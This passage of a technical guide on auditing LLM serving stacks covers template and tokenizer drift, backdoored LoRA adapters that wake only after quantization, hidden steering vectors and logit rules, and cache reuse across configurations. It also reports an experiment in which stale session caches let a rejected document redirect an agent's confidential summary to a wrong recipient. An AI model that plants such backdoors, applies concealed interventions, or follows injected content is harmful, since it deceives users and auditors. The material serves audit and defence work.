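An auditor can learn more by extracting the template and comparing it line by line with the one in the developer's original repository. Fogel and colleagues released a tool for this, but warn that it would raise too many false alarms at scale because many organisations customise their templates for good reasons. This is less of a problem in an audit of one system, because the auditor can ask the operator to explain each difference, and the altered templates in the study differed from the originals by fewer than ten lines.

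### One text, several token sequences

Even correctly rendered text can correspond to more than one token sequence. vLLM's *No More Retokenization Drift* gives the example of "HAVING", which a model may generate as "H" and "AVING" but a tokenizer may later split into "HAV" and "ING".

The model's input also depends on how software assembles the text. *Tokenization Gotchas*, on hamel.dev, compares two tools preparing the same opening of a prompt, in which a start marker comes before an instruction marker in square brackets. One tool encodes the two markers separately and joins the resulting numbers, while the other joins the text before encoding it. The tools produce different numbers for the opening bracket.

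A third ambiguity affects security. Suppose a customer types the characters that spell a model's assistant marker. Willison (2024) uses the tokenizer of Microsoft's Phi-3-mini to show that these characters can become either the real control token or six ordinary tokens. In the first case, the model receives the same token that marks a genuine change of speaker.

| Logged text | One token sequence | Another token sequence | Would a token count differ? |
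|---|---|---|---|
| "HAVING" | H, AVING | HAV, ING | No |
| Start marker and bracketed instruction marker | 1, 518, 25580, 29962 | 1, 29961, 25580, 29962 | No |
| The characters of the assistant marker | 32001 | 529, 29989, 465, 22137, 29989, 29958 | Yes |

The operator should therefore log token IDs, which can be converted back to text, because the IDs can't always be recovered from the text alone. Tool calls make this problem worse. The server parses the model's output into a structured object and later writes the object back out as text, which can change the spacing. Some parsers also correct the model's errors, so the log shows a valid call where the model wrote an invalid one.

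It is less clear how much an unusual split changes an answer. The best-documented harm is in training, where vLLM links mismatched tokens to instability and LMSYS (2026) calls keeping the exact sequence "Token-In-Token-Out". An auditor needs the same sequence to rerun the original computation. A doubled start marker does more direct harm. Hugging Face's *Transformers documentation* warns that it hurts the model's performance and can appear when a program renders the text and then tokenizes it with the default settings.

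The auditor should request the tokenizer files, the settings for special tokens and the token IDs. The IDs need the same privacy protection as the messages, since anyone with the tokenizer can convert them back into text.

### Truncation and images

A model can process only a limited number of tokens, and a server may shorten an input that exceeds the limit. According to a post in the OpenAI forum thread *Compact a Response with Previous Response ID*, the API determines when to discard messages if truncation is set to "auto". The log of such a request might contain a long policy with a hail exclusion on its last page, while the model received every page but that one. If the input was truncated, the decoded text will be missing its beginning, its end or a part in between. The auditor should ask for the token limit, the truncation rule and the token counts before and after truncation.

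Images go through a similar step. Suppose the customer attaches a photograph of a dented roof. OpenAI's *Compact a response* reference page lists a "detail" setting for image inputs, which controls the version of the image sent to the model and defaults to "auto". A log that records "auto" doesn't show which version the model received, and shrinking the photograph may erase small dents.

Token IDs aren't enough to check an image input, because the model receives the image as numerical data and the token list may hold only placeholders for it. The auditor should ask for the image after preprocessing, or at least its digest, its dimensions and the settings used. A digest of the original upload only proves which image the customer sent.

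### Comparing the final input with the log

The check itself is a comparison between the tokens the model received and the tokens the log predicts. Let $m$ be the logged messages, $r$ the template or other rendering program, and $e$ the tokenizer. The predicted sequence is

$$\hat{T} = e(r(m))$$

The auditor obtains the actual sequence $T$ from the operator and decodes $T$ and $\hat{T}$ into the texts $d(T)$ and $d(\hat{T})$, leaving the special markers visible. There are three possible results.

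- If $T = \hat{T}$, the logged messages and the template account for all the text the model received. They don't account for images, or for cached state that outlives deleted text.
- If $T \neq \hat{T}$ but $d(T) = d(\hat{T})$, the text is the same and the tokens differ. The server may have used another tokenizer version, or it may have correctly kept the tokens that the model generated on an earlier turn.
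- If the decoded texts differ, something added, removed or changed text along the way, and the auditor can trace each difference to the step that caused it.

When choosing $r$, the auditor should take the template from the developer's repository, or at least read the decoded text in full. If the template comes from an approved file that somebody had already altered, the hidden instruction will appear in both sequences and they will match.

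For the hail question, the insurer's log might contain version 12 of its instructions and the customer's five-word question. The decoded input might contain a line with the date, version 11 of the instructions, two paragraphs of the policy and the question. The date probably came from the host and the paragraphs from the insurer's retrieval system. Both may be harmless, but the claim under audit was that the model received only the instructions and the question, so the insurer would have to amend it. The use of version 11 directly contradicts the claim and is an audit finding.

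$T$ should come from the engine, after the last program that can change it has run. Since version 0.10.2, vLLM can return the prompt's token IDs after applying the template, so an organisation that runs its own models on vLLM can log them with one extra setting. To check whether the log covers hidden instructions, the organisation can change those instructions on a test server and see whether the logged token IDs change.

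Customers of a hosted service often can't do this. OpenAI's public API gives token counts but not token IDs, according to Microsoft's documentation for its Agent-lightning training tool. If the tokenizer is public, the auditor can still compare the reported count with the length of $\hat{T}$, but a match proves little because a host could replace one instruction with another of the same length. Without the IDs, an auditor can at most record the host's hidden instructions as "asserted by the provider", or as "unchecked" if the provider has said nothing about them.

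## Checking what ran around the verified weights

Suppose the insurer has logged the exact tokens of the hail question, those tokens match the declared input, and the model file passes its hash check. The answer can still come from a different function, because the serving stack may convert the weights or add to them in memory. The stack also compiles the code that runs the weights and applies its own rules to the resulting scores.

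### Adapters

Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, introduced adapters that add a product of two thin matrices, $BA$, to a weight matrix $W_0$. If $W_0$ has $d$ rows and $k$ columns, $B$ has $d$ rows and $r$ columns, and $A$ has $r$ rows and $k$ columns. The rank $r$ is small, sometimes one or two. The adapted matrix is

$$W = W_0 + \frac{\alpha}{r}BA$$

where the constant $\alpha$ sets the adapter's strength. A two-by-two example with $r = 1$ and $\alpha = 1$ shows the effect:

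$$W_0 = \begin{pmatrix} 2 & 0 \\ 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix}, \quad BA = \begin{pmatrix} -1 \\ 1 \end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} -1 & 0 \\ 1 & 0 \end{pmatrix}, \quad W = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 \\ 1 & 1 \end{pmatrix}$$

We can treat the two outputs as scores for "yes" and "no". For the input $(1, 1)$, the original matrix gives $(2, 1)$, so "yes" scores higher, and the adapted one gives $(1, 2)$, so "no" scores higher. For the input $(0, 1)$, both matrices give $(0, 1)$. A test that used only inputs like $(0, 1)$, for which the matrices give the same output, would not reveal the adapter.

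Adapters are small enough to swap easily. For GPT-3, which has 175 billion parameters, Hu and colleagues reduced the file saved for each task from 350 GB to 35 MB. A host can keep one copy of the base model in memory and change adapters while the service runs.

The host can apply an adapter in two ways, and a check of the weights in memory detects only one of them. If the host merges the adapter, it overwrites $W_0$ with $W$, and a digest of the loaded weights changes. If it instead computes $W_0x$ and $\frac{\alpha}{r}BAx$ separately and adds the results, the base weights don't change and their digest still matches. Hosts have a good reason to use the second method, because it lets requests in the same batch use different adapters. The auditor therefore needs the adapter's identity for each request, even if the entry is "none". The identity should include $\alpha$ as well as the two matrices,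 because doubling $\alpha$ in the example moves the scores for the first input from $(1, 2)$ to $(0, 3)$.

Knowing which adapter ran doesn't show that it is harmless. *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* (2026) notes that an organisation that downloads an adapter from a public hub usually has the weights but can't verify the training data or the author. *Weight space Detection of Backdoors in LoRA Adapters* (2026) screens adapters using only their weights, which suits such an organisation. By default, though, it assumes the attacker hasn't designed the adapter to evade the detector.

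### Lower precision

A host may also convert the weights to a smaller number format while loading them. In the simplest method, a weight $w$ becomes

$$Q(w) = s \cdot \mathrm{clip}\big(\mathrm{round}(w/s),\, -2^{b-1},\, 2^{b-1}-1\big)$$

where $b$ is the number of bits and $s$ is a scale shared by a group of weights. With four bits and a scale of 0.1, a weight of 0.34 becomes 0.3. The file hash then covers 0.34 while the model computes with 0.3.

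Such rounding usually does little damage, but an attacker can exploit it. Li, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Hijacking a Trusted LLM in Real-World Quantized Deployments*, trained adapters that behave properly on the full-precision model and misbehave once somebody quantizes it. As a toy example, suppose a moderation system blocks a text when its score is above zero, and for one kind of text the score equals a single weight, 0.34. An adapter that adds −0.32 leaves a score of 0.02, so the system still blocks the text. Quantization rounds the weight to 0.30, which makes the score 0.30 − 0.32 = −0.02, and the text gets through.

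The real attack spreads this effect over many weights. Li and colleagues trained each adapter against several quantization methods, because the attacker doesn't know which one the victim will use. Once quantized, a moderation adapter labelled unsafe requests safe, a financial one labelled negative news neutral, and a third called the wrong function. The attack stayed dormant at full precision and worked across five quantization methods, with no trigger phrase and no change to the base model. The wrong answers were in the correct format, so a downstream program would have accepted them. The poisoned adapters' weight statistics were also close to those of a benign adapter.

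An approval test at full precision therefore doesn't establish how the quantized system behaves. Li and colleagues propose testing the adapter on both the original base model and the exact quantized version that will be deployed, and repeating the test whenever the quantization settings change. The developer's published digest is for the original file, so to get a reference value for the converted weights, the auditor has to run the same conversion on a trusted copy and hash the result.

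### Weights that change in memory

A loaded-weight digest is a hash of the numbers in memory after loading, conversion and any merging. It is better evidence than a file hash, but faulty hardware or somebody with access to the machine can still change the weights afterwards. In bfloat16, a common 16-bit number format, flipping a single bit can turn 0.5 into about $1.7 \times 10^{38}$ or about 0.504, depending on the bit. The first error would probably wreck any answer that used the weight, while the second could go unnoticed for months. Error-correcting memory repairs many such faults, so an auditor should ask for the machine's memory error log.

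Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *AttestLLM*, describe a system that keeps checking after the model has started. They designed it for phones and similar devices whose maker wants only its approved model to run. A protected area of the processor repeatedly picks a few layers at random and tests them for a hidden watermark. If somebody has altered $m$ of $L$ layers and each round checks $c$ of them, the chance that $n$ rounds all miss the change is

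$$\left(\frac{\binom{L-m}{c}}{\binom{L}{c}}\right)^{n}$$

If one layer out of 32 is altered and each round checks four, the chance that every round misses the change is about 7% after twenty rounds. If a round runs every 50 tokens, a single 100-token reply gets only two rounds, and the chance that both miss the change is 77%.

AttestLLM also monitors the memory pages that hold the model and stops the model if anything modifies them. This is meant to catch an adapter inserted between rounds. But it relies on the operating system to report changes, and an auditor who doubts the host has little reason to trust those reports. The operating system also may not report a bit flipped by a hardware fault.

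### Changes to activations

A host can leave the weights alone and change the numbers passing between layers. The usual method adds a steering vector $v$, a direction associated with some behaviour, to the activations $h$ at a chosen layer:

$$h' = h + cv$$

The constant $c$ sets the strength. This adds no tokens to the prompt, and every weight digest still matches.

In June 2026, Anthropic announced interventions of this kind in the system card for its new model, Claude Fable 5. Willison (2026) quotes the card in *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know*. Anthropic wanted to limit the model's help with building rival frontier models. It listed prompt modification, steering vectors and parameter-efficient fine-tuning (which includes LoRA) as possible methods, and said that users would not see the intervention. Anthropic expected the intervention to affect about 0.03% of traffic.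 After researchers protested, the company switched to a visible safeguard that passes such requests to another model.

The revised version of Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) confirms that the launch safeguards involved "runtime modification of Claude's capabilities", but doesn't specify which of the listed methods Anthropic used. It also states that Fable 5 has the same underlying weights as Claude Mythos 5, a restricted model with some safeguards removed, so checking the base weights couldn't distinguish the two products. Only 0.03% of traffic was affected, so a random sample of 200 requests had a 94% chance of including no affected request. An auditor who never asked about training large models might not have triggered the safeguard.

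Forethought's *Notes on Inference Integrity* argues that a company could hide such changes more easily than a change in training goals, since it could apply them to a few users and withdraw them quickly. The public learned about this one only because Anthropic mentioned it in its own document. Forethought wants companies to publish "system specs" that describe the behaviour of the whole deployed system. A spec would give an auditor a declared configuration to check, although publishing it wouldn't prove that the servers followed it.

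### Rules applied to the logits

The last opportunity to change the choice of token comes after the model has computed its logits. Camargo writes the served probability of a token $w$ as

$$P'(w) \propto P(w)\, e^{\lambda s(w)}$$

where $P(w)$ is the model's own probability, $s(w)$ is a score for how much the host favours the token, and $\lambda$ is the strength of the preference. The symbol $\propto$ means that the host rescales the results so that they add up to one.

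Suppose the customer asks the insurer's assistant for a roofer, and the next token will be one of three firms' names. The host sets $\lambda = 1$ and gives Cedar a score of 1 and the other two firms 0.

| Token | Model's probability | Multiplied by | Product | Served probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alder | 0.500 | 1 | 0.500 | 0.372 |
| Birch | 0.300 | 1 | 0.300 | 0.223 |
| Cedar | 0.200 | 2.718 | 0.544 | 0.405 |

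Greedy sampling would now recommend Cedar instead of Alder. With random sampling, Cedar's share roughly doubles. The input tokens and the weights are unchanged, so neither contains any trace of the preference. The answer doesn't look suspicious either, because Cedar was always a possible recommendation.

Camargo presents this only as a possibility, but watermarking is a disclosed use of the same mechanism. In the scheme Camargo cites, a pseudorandom rule divides the vocabulary into preferred tokens and others, and the server makes the preferred ones slightly more likely. Software that has the rule can later detect the excess of preferred tokens. Google's SynthID-Text extended this approach toward large-scale use.

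Camargo also points out that $\lambda$ could vary with the user. An auditor's test account might get $\lambda = 0$ while customers get 1. The most direct evidence is a record of the logits before and after each rule, made for the request under audit. From the two columns of probabilities in the table, an auditor can recover the preference for Cedar over Alder:

$$\ln\frac{0.405}{0.200} - \ln\frac{0.372}{0.500} \approx 1$$

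Few operators will store this for every token because a vocabulary can have more than a hundred thousand entries. Storing the applied settings, a digest of each rule and the logits of the top few candidates would take much less space, but it would miss a rule that affected only tokens outside those candidates.

### Three faults in Claude's servers in 2025

Anthropic's postmortem of August and September 2025 describes three overlapping faults that show how accidental changes around the weights can produce bad answers. The company serves Claude on Amazon's Trainium chips, NVIDIA's GPUs and Google's TPUs.

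| Fault | Dates | Models | Record that could have linked answers to it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requests sent to long-context servers | From 5 August; routing fix on 4 September, then a staged rollout | Sonnet 4 | Server pool |
| Corrupted token generation | 25 August to 2 September | Opus 4.1, Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 | Digest of the runtime configuration |
| Wrong candidates in token selection | From 25 or 26 August (the postmortem gives both); rollbacks on 4 and 12 September | Haiku 3.5; possibly Opus 3 and Sonnet 4 | Build identity, including the compiler |

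The routing fault affected 16% of Sonnet 4 requests in its worst hour, but the rate depended heavily on where a customer bought access. It peaked at 0.18% of Sonnet 4 requests on Amazon Bedrock and stayed below 0.0004% on Google's Vertex AI. An auditor who tested only through Vertex AI would almost certainly have missed it.

The second fault came from a misconfiguration on the TPU servers. A performance optimisation occasionally gave a high probability to tokens that made no sense in context. Some people who asked a question in English got Thai characters in the middle of the answer, and some code contained obvious syntax errors.

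The third fault had a longer history. In December 2024 Anthropic found that its TPU code sometimes dropped the most probable token at temperature zero, where the sampler should always pick that token. The cause was a mismatch in precision:

1. The model computed next-token probabilities in bfloat16.
2. The TPU's vector processor works natively with 32-bit numbers, so the compiler could speed things up by converting some operations to 32 bits. A compiler option allowed this by default.
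3. Operations that should have agreed on the most probable token were then comparing numbers at different precisions.
4. When they disagreed, that token could disappear from the candidates.

Suppose, for example, that one operation computes the highest token probability as 0.4010 in 32 bits, and another keeps only the tokens whose probability reaches that maximum. The nearest bfloat16 value to 0.4010 is about 0.4004. If the second operation uses this rounded value for the most likely token, it removes that token because 0.4004 is below 0.4010.

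Anthropic added a workaround in December. In late August 2025 it rewrote the sampling code to fix the precision problem and removed the workaround, which exposed a second bug that the workaround had been hiding. To save time, the code used an approximate routine to find the $k$ most probable tokens. The approximation should have affected only unlikely candidates, but the bug sometimes made it drop the most probable token. The failure depended on batch size, model configuration, which operations ran before and after the routine, and whether debugging tools were turned on, so the same prompt could work once and fail the next time.

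Anthropic replaced the approximate routine with an exact one and moved some operations to 32 bits. It warned that the corrected version might include slightly different tokens near the cutoff that excludes unlikely ones, so a few customers might want to adjust their settings. The fix itself changed the function slightly, which is another reason to record the build.

Anthropic's usual checks, which included benchmarks, safety evaluations and small trial deployments, missed these faults for several reasons. Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake, so a bad token didn't necessarily lower a benchmark score, and the evaluations were noisy. The faults had different symptoms on different platforms, which made the complaints look random. Privacy rules limited engineers' access to the conversations that had gone wrong. When complaints rose sharply on 29 August, nobody immediately connected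 them with that day's routine load-balancing change.

Recording the server pool and build with each request would have helped with that last problem. Engineers could have compared complaint rates between pools and builds without reading anyone's conversation. The records would have shown which build produced each answer, but not whether that build was faulty.

More direct tests might also have found the third fault. One commenter quoted in InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* noted that unit tests, which check one piece of code against a known result, seemed to be missing. A test could have compared the approximate routine with an exact one on the same logits. Because the bug was so erratic, a reliable test would have had to use the production build and many batch sizes. Anthropic's own plan relies on running more sensitive evaluations continuously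 on production systems.

### Which model answered

Some routing to other models is deliberate. When Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, it announced that the less capable Claude Opus 4.8 would answer requests that safety classifiers flagged, and that users would be told. It put the rate at under 5% of sessions on average, but the rate for a particular workload can differ widely. On Terminal-Bench 2.1, a set of command-line coding tasks, 20.9% of Fable 5's trials fell back to Opus 4.8, according to the system card.

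The fallback model has also changed. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable models* now lists Opus 5 for flagged biology requests and Opus 4.8 for offensive cybersecurity requests. The classifiers check files, search results and memory as well as the user's message, so a document that the insurer's software retrieved could cause a switch even if the customer's question was harmless.

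A log that stores only requests will show Fable 5 regardless of which model answered. Claude's apps identify the model that answered with a notice and a label. Developers who use the API have to turn fallback on, and Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback* describes what the response then contains: a top-level field with the name of the model that produced the returned message, a marker in the content for each handoff, and a usage list with an entry for every attempt. A log of responses can also mislead, depending on when the switch happened.

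| What happened | Where to find the answering model | How a log could mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Fable declined before writing anything | Model field, handoff marker, usage list | It stores only the requested model |
| Fable declined partway through a streamed answer | Handoff marker, final usage list | The opening event names Fable, and two models wrote parts of the text |
| Fable declined partway through an answer that wasn't streamed | Model field, handoff marker, usage list | It omits Fable's discarded text |
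| An earlier turn had already switched | Model field, usage list | This turn has no handoff marker |

The last case arises because the API keeps a record of a switch for about an hour and can send later turns straight to the fallback model. A program that counts handoff markers will miss those turns. Testers can make the choice explicit by listing the permitted fallback models in the test settings, as described in the documentation for an evaluation tool from UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute.

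A model name isn't enough to identify the computation. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are two names for one set of weights. In the 2025 routing fault, the name "Sonnet 4" could have been accurate for every misrouted request, because the requests went to the wrong type of server.

### Evidence to request

For the hail answer, the auditor should ask for the following records, written by the server when it handled the request and linked to the request's ID.

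| Mechanism | Evidence | What could still be wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Adapter | Digest of its matrices, its strength and its base model, or "none" | The named adapter may contain a backdoor |
| Lower precision | Number formats, conversion method and settings | Nobody may have tested the model at that precision |
| Change in memory | Loaded-weight digests from before and after the answer; memory error log | Somebody may have made a change and reversed it between the two checks |
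| Change to activations | Each vector's digest, layer, strength and triggering condition, or "none" | The list may be incomplete |
| Logit rules | Applied sampling settings, a digest of each rule, and logits before and after | Stored logits may cover only the top candidates |
| Compiled code | Build identity: digests of the engine, compiler, options and drivers | The declared build may have a fault |
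| Routing | Answering model, server pool and worker | The worker may not have run the configuration declared for its pool |

The build identity also helps an auditor check entries that read "none". A list that doesn't mention a steering vector doesn't prove that none was applied. With the source code and a way to reproduce the build, the auditor can check whether the software can apply a steering vector and, if so, which setting turns it on. Many closed providers won't give an outside auditor that access, and "none" then has the status "asserted by the provider".

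## Checking stored attention state reused between requests

An auditor can confirm the tokens of the hail question, the weights in memory, the adapter and the sampling rules, and still miss part of the computation, because the server may have done that part earlier, while answering someone else's request. The keys and values in the KV cache take a lot of computation to produce, so many servers keep them after a request ends and reuse them when another request seems to match.

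### How a server decides that two requests match

Most servers find stored state with a cache key, a lookup label that has nothing to do with the key vectors inside attention. In vLLM, each worker has its own local prefix cache. According to vLLM's *Automatic Prefix Caching*, the engine splits a token sequence into blocks of fixed length and computes a cache key for each full block $j$:

$$h_j = H(h_{j-1},\; t_j,\; e_j)$$

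Here $H$ is a hash function, $h_{j-1}$ is the preceding block's cache key, and $t_j$ is the current block's tokens. The extras $e_j$ can include the adapter's ID, a digest of any image, and a salt, which is a string that customers can add to keep their cached state separate from everyone else's. The token list holds only placeholders for an image, so without the digest, photographs of two different roofs could produce the same cache key.

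Each cache key contains the one before it, so a match on one block implies a match on everything earlier. If blocks hold four tokens and a new request shares its first ten with an old one, the server reuses the first two blocks. It recomputes everything from the ninth token on, because the third block matches on only two of its four tokens. SGLang, another open-source engine, stores prefixes in a tree instead, with much the same effect.

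A local cache helps only the worker that filled it. Large services often add a shared tier, a store outside the workers that lets one worker load state that another computed. A program called a connector sits between the engine and this store. It computes the cache keys and can use only the information that the engine passes to it.

An application that runs a model directly may keep a session cache for each conversation and give the model only the new tokens on each turn. It continues from whatever the cache contains, so nothing compares the old text with the new.

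| Cache | Who can reuse the state | What has to match |
|---|---|---|
| Local prefix cache in vLLM | Later requests on the same worker | All tokens from the start of the sequence, the adapter ID, image digests and salt |
| Shared tier | Requests on any connected worker | All tokens from the start, the model name and a few settings |
| Session cache | Later turns of the same session | The session's identifier |
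| Position-independent cache | Any request containing the same passage | The passage's tokens, whatever comes before them |

vLLM calls prefix caching "almost a free lunch" that doesn't change the model's outputs. This is true only if two requests with the same cache key would have produced the same state.

### One collision between two adapters

In each layer, the model computes the key and value of token $i$ as

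$$k_i = W_K u_i, \qquad v_i = W_V u_i$$

where $u_i$ is the list of numbers that enters the layer for that token. It depends on all the earlier tokens and on the weights of all the earlier layers. The stored state is therefore a function of the tokens $x$ and the configuration $c$, which we can write as $\mathrm{KV}(x, c)$. A different adapter, rounded weights, a newer version of the model or a steering vector can all change it while $x$ stays the same.

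Suppose the insurer serves one base model with two adapters. Adapter A handles standard policies, which cover hail, and adapter B handles budget policies, which don't. Each adapter runs on its own worker, and the workers share a cache tier whose keys don't include the adapter. A standard customer sends the hail question, and then a budget customer sends the same question. The same standing instructions surround it in both prompts.

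1. Worker A computes the state for the prompt and stores it under a cache key made from the tokens and the base model's name.
2. Worker B receives the second request. Its local cache is empty, so it asks the shared tier.
3. The connector computes the same cache key, because the tokens and the model name are the same. The store returns the state from worker A.
4. Worker B computes the rest of the answer with adapter B's weights, but attends to a prompt that adapter A processed.

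To put numbers on step 4, imagine a single attention unit whose two outputs are scores for "covered" and "excluded". The word "hail" falls inside a full cached block. Adapter A gives it the value $(2, 1)$ and adapter B gives it $(1, 2)$. The newest token has the value $(1, 1)$ under adapter B, and the unit puts a weight of 0.8 on "hail" and 0.2 on the newest token. With the correct state, the result is

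$$0.8\,(1, 2) + 0.2\,(1, 1) = (1.0,\ 1.8)$$

so "excluded" scores higher. With the reused state, it is

$$0.8\,(2, 1) + 0.2\,(1, 1) = (1.8,\ 1.0)$$

and the budget customer hears that the policy covers hail. In a real model, the cached key vectors would differ too and would change the weights of 0.8 and 0.2.

Nothing in the usual records looks wrong. The request named adapter B, worker B had loaded adapter B, the token IDs match the declared input, and the server raised no error.

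### What happens when the cache key leaves something out

Song and colleagues found this gap in real software and call it provenance-blind reuse. They read the source code of three vLLM connectors (LMCache, Mooncake and vLLM's own filesystem store) and found that none included the adapter, weight precision, weight version or customer's salt in the cache key. vLLM's local cache did separate adapters and salts, but the connectors never received that information. The researchers reproduced the collisions on running systems with LMCache and the filesystem store, but relied on the code alone for Mooncake.

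In each test, one legitimate worker filled the shared store under one configuration and another requested the same tokens under a different one, with no attacker involved. The adapter test used one adapter trained to label film reviews normally and another trained to reverse the labels. The reversing adapter reversed the labels on 94 of 100 short reviews when it ran on its own, but on only 64 when it reused the normal adapter's state.

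| Setting that differed | Result of reusing the other configuration's state |
|---|---|
| Adapter | Accuracy fell from 94% to 64% |
| Weight version | Accuracy fell by 14.3 points on a model with 0.5 billion parameters; a 1.4-point fall at 32 billion was within chance |
| Weight precision | 34 of 40 outputs changed, without a significant loss of accuracy |
| Number format of the cache, on SGLang | Accuracy on a reasoning task fell to zero |
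| Customer's salt | By timing responses, an attacker picked another customer's prompt out of 100 candidates 93% of the time |

The salt belongs in a separate category because it doesn't change the computation. Leaving it out exposes customers' prompts, but their answers stay the same.

The adapter result is close to a worst case, since the two adapters were designed to disagree about every review. When an ordinary base model filled the store and its instruction-tuned version reused the state, 18 of 20 prompts collided, but accuracy stayed at 94%. On school mathematics problems, the change in accuracy was too small to distinguish from chance, because the model did most of its reasoning after the cached part. The harm seems to require two configurations that disagree about something the cached text determines, as the insurer's two adapters would.

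Even a small amount of cached state from another adapter can lower accuracy. In another test, Song and colleagues varied how much of the cached prompt came from the other adapter. Accuracy fell from 92% to 76% when the first 33 tokens did, and adding more made little further difference. An auditor therefore can't dismiss a partial cache hit just because it covered only the opening instructions.

It is harder to say how often a fleet would mix up state in practice, because production traces don't record which configuration produced each piece of state. In the researchers' constructed workloads, between 1.5% and 83.5% of requests reused state from a different configuration. In a four-worker test, spreading requests evenly produced about 10% cross-configuration reuse, while sending each customer back to the same worker produced almost none. The risk is highest during a model update, because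 a newly started worker has an empty local cache and reads the shared store on every request. When the old version had filled that store, all 100 test requests received old state, and accuracy was 73%, compared with 92% after the researchers' repair.

The auditor of the hail answer can therefore ask when the worker started and whether anyone had changed an adapter or a model version shortly before.

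### The KV provenance contract

Song and colleagues propose a rule for cache keys, which they call the KV provenance contract. It has two parts. For any tokens $x$ and any two configurations $c_1$ and $c_2$, different state must lead to different cache keys:

$$\mathrm{KV}(x, c_1) \neq \mathrm{KV}(x, c_2) \;\Rightarrow\; \mathrm{Key}(x, c_1) \neq \mathrm{Key}(x, c_2)$$

Two configurations that may not share state must also get different cache keys, even if their state is identical. The second part covers salts.

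The rule applies to a declared list of settings, and each setting needs an identity that is the same on every worker. One worker may assign an adapter the number 3 while another assigns the same adapter the number 7, so putting the number into the cache key would stop them from sharing state they could safely reuse. Names and file paths can stay the same even when an adapter's weights change. SGLang 0.5.20 includes both in its cache key, and when the researchers replaced an adapter's weights without renaming the file, a new worker loaded the old adapter's state for all 5,376 tokens of the prefix.

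The researchers fixed this in SGLang by using a fingerprint of the adapter's contents. Their vLLM version uses the adapter's name, so it would presumably still miss a replacement with the same name. An auditor who reads "adapter ID" in a description of a cache key should ask whether the ID is derived from the adapter's contents or is only a name.

In vLLM, a scheduler looks up stored state before the computation and a worker writes new state after it, so both need the adapter and salt to compute the same cache key. The worker's copy of the request didn't reliably include them. If only the scheduler used them, the worker would store state under a different key from the one the scheduler looked up. This wouldn't cause wrong answers, but the cache would silently stop working.

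Including the full set of settings in the cache key stopped reuse across configurations in every case tested, while reuse within a configuration continued. The average delay on a cache hit changed by at most 0.34 milliseconds, less than the variation between runs. The main drawback is the extra space needed, since storing the same twelve prefixes for four configurations took 856 MB instead of 214 MB. In a store too small for the extra copies, the time to the first token rose from 0.024 to 0.065 seconds and throughput fell from 42 to 15 requests per second. An operator might want to shorten the cache key to save space and avoid this slowdown.

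The researchers also ran their checker for omitted settings on a serving engine. Two workers that differed in one setting wrote the same documents to a shared store, and the checker looked for entries with the same cache key but different bytes. When the researchers deliberately left the weight version out of the key, the checker found conflicts on 42 of 45 pages of stored state. When they left out the adapter, it found conflicts on 42 of 43. Restoring each setting to the key removed the conflicts. An insurer that runs its own servers could do this test on two spare workers before approving a release.

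### A session that keeps a rejected document

Some applications reuse cached state without computing a cache key, so a correct key design doesn't protect them. *Aborted but Not Forgotten* (Zhang and Yang, 2026) studies session caches in agents, which are programs that let a model take actions such as sending messages. Agents often explore a step and then reject it. The application removes the rejected step from its transcript, but if it keeps the session's cache object, the model still attends to attention keys and values computed from the rejected text.

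In their main experiment, an agent had to send a confidential financial summary to an approved recipient, "finance-desk". Before the decision, the agent saw a retrieved document, a tool result or a user message that named a different recipient. The application rejected that step and deleted it from the transcript, then gave the model a final instruction to choose the recipient and deliver the summary. The researchers tested each of the three kinds of source with three strengths of wording on seven open-weight models, for a total of 63 cases.

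They ran each case in four ways, always with greedy sampling.

| State before the final instruction | Rejected text in the request? | Deliveries to the wrong recipient |
|---|---|---|
| Session cache kept after the rejection | No | 25 of 63 |
| Cache rebuilt from the cleaned transcript | No | 0 of 63 |
| Full restart with the cleaned transcript | No | 0 of 63 |
| Full restart with the rejected text put back | Yes | 25 of 63 |

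The experiment is convincing because the runs in the first two rows differed only in their cached state. In both, the application fed the model the same tokens at the decision step, and the wrong recipient's name wasn't among them. The last row shows that keeping the cache had the same effect in each case as leaving the rejected text in the prompt.

The retained cache was also longer, which shifts the position of every later token and could have caused the wrong deliveries. To test this, Zhang and Yang replaced the wrong recipient's name with the same number of neutral tokens and kept everything else in place. None of the 25 wrong deliveries happened again. In another set of controls, the rejected step named the approved recipient, and every delivery was correct.

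Phi-3.5-mini and GLM-4-9B sent the summary to the wrong recipient in all nine of their cases, Granite-3.3-8B in six, Qwen2.5-14B in one, and the other three models in none. The retained cache still contained the rejected text in all 63 cases, but this changed the action in only 25. An auditor who looked only at actions would have missed the fault in three of the seven models.

Seven of 21 cases failed even when the rejected text only stated a recipient, compared with ten of 21 when it demanded one. Telling the model in advance to ignore rejected content reduced failures from 25 to 14 in the 45 cases where the researchers tried it, but made no difference for GLM-4-9B. The instruction's limited effect makes sense because nothing in the cached state marks the content as rejected.

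The problem also occurred with ordinary tools, both when the researchers reused the cache as the documentation for Hugging Face's Transformers library describes and when they reversed the step with LangGraph, a popular framework for building agents that can return to a saved checkpoint. LangGraph restored the transcript correctly, but its guarantees don't cover a cache held by another program. Rebuilding the cache solved the problem, as did cutting it back to its earlier length or restoring a saved copy.

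These findings apply to applications that keep a session's cache object and add to it, not to the prefix caches in vLLM and SGLang, which look up state by the tokens of the incoming request. If the request no longer contains the rejected document, the request's cache key doesn't match the state that includes it, so the server doesn't use that state. The llama.cpp server is also safe by default because it compares the new request with the stored one and keeps only the opening they share, though an application can bring the problem back by saving and restoring a cache itself. Zhang and Yang list the hidden caches of commercial providers as unknown.

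With a session cache, the token IDs of the last request are only part of the model's input. The auditor needs every token the application has added to the session's cache since the cache was last rebuilt, including tokens from steps the transcript no longer shows. Suppose the insurer's agent had opened an old brochure that promised hail cover, and the application had rejected it as out of date. The brochure would appear in a log of calls to the model but not in the conversation the insurer gives the auditor.

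### An intervention can outlast its removal

Stored state can also carry the effects of steering. In *Latent Introspection* (2026), Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues tested whether a model could detect changes to its activations. They applied a steering vector for a concept such as "death" or "programming" to Qwen2.5-Coder-32B while it built the cache for a fixed opening exchange. They then removed the vector and asked the model whether anyone had injected a concept.

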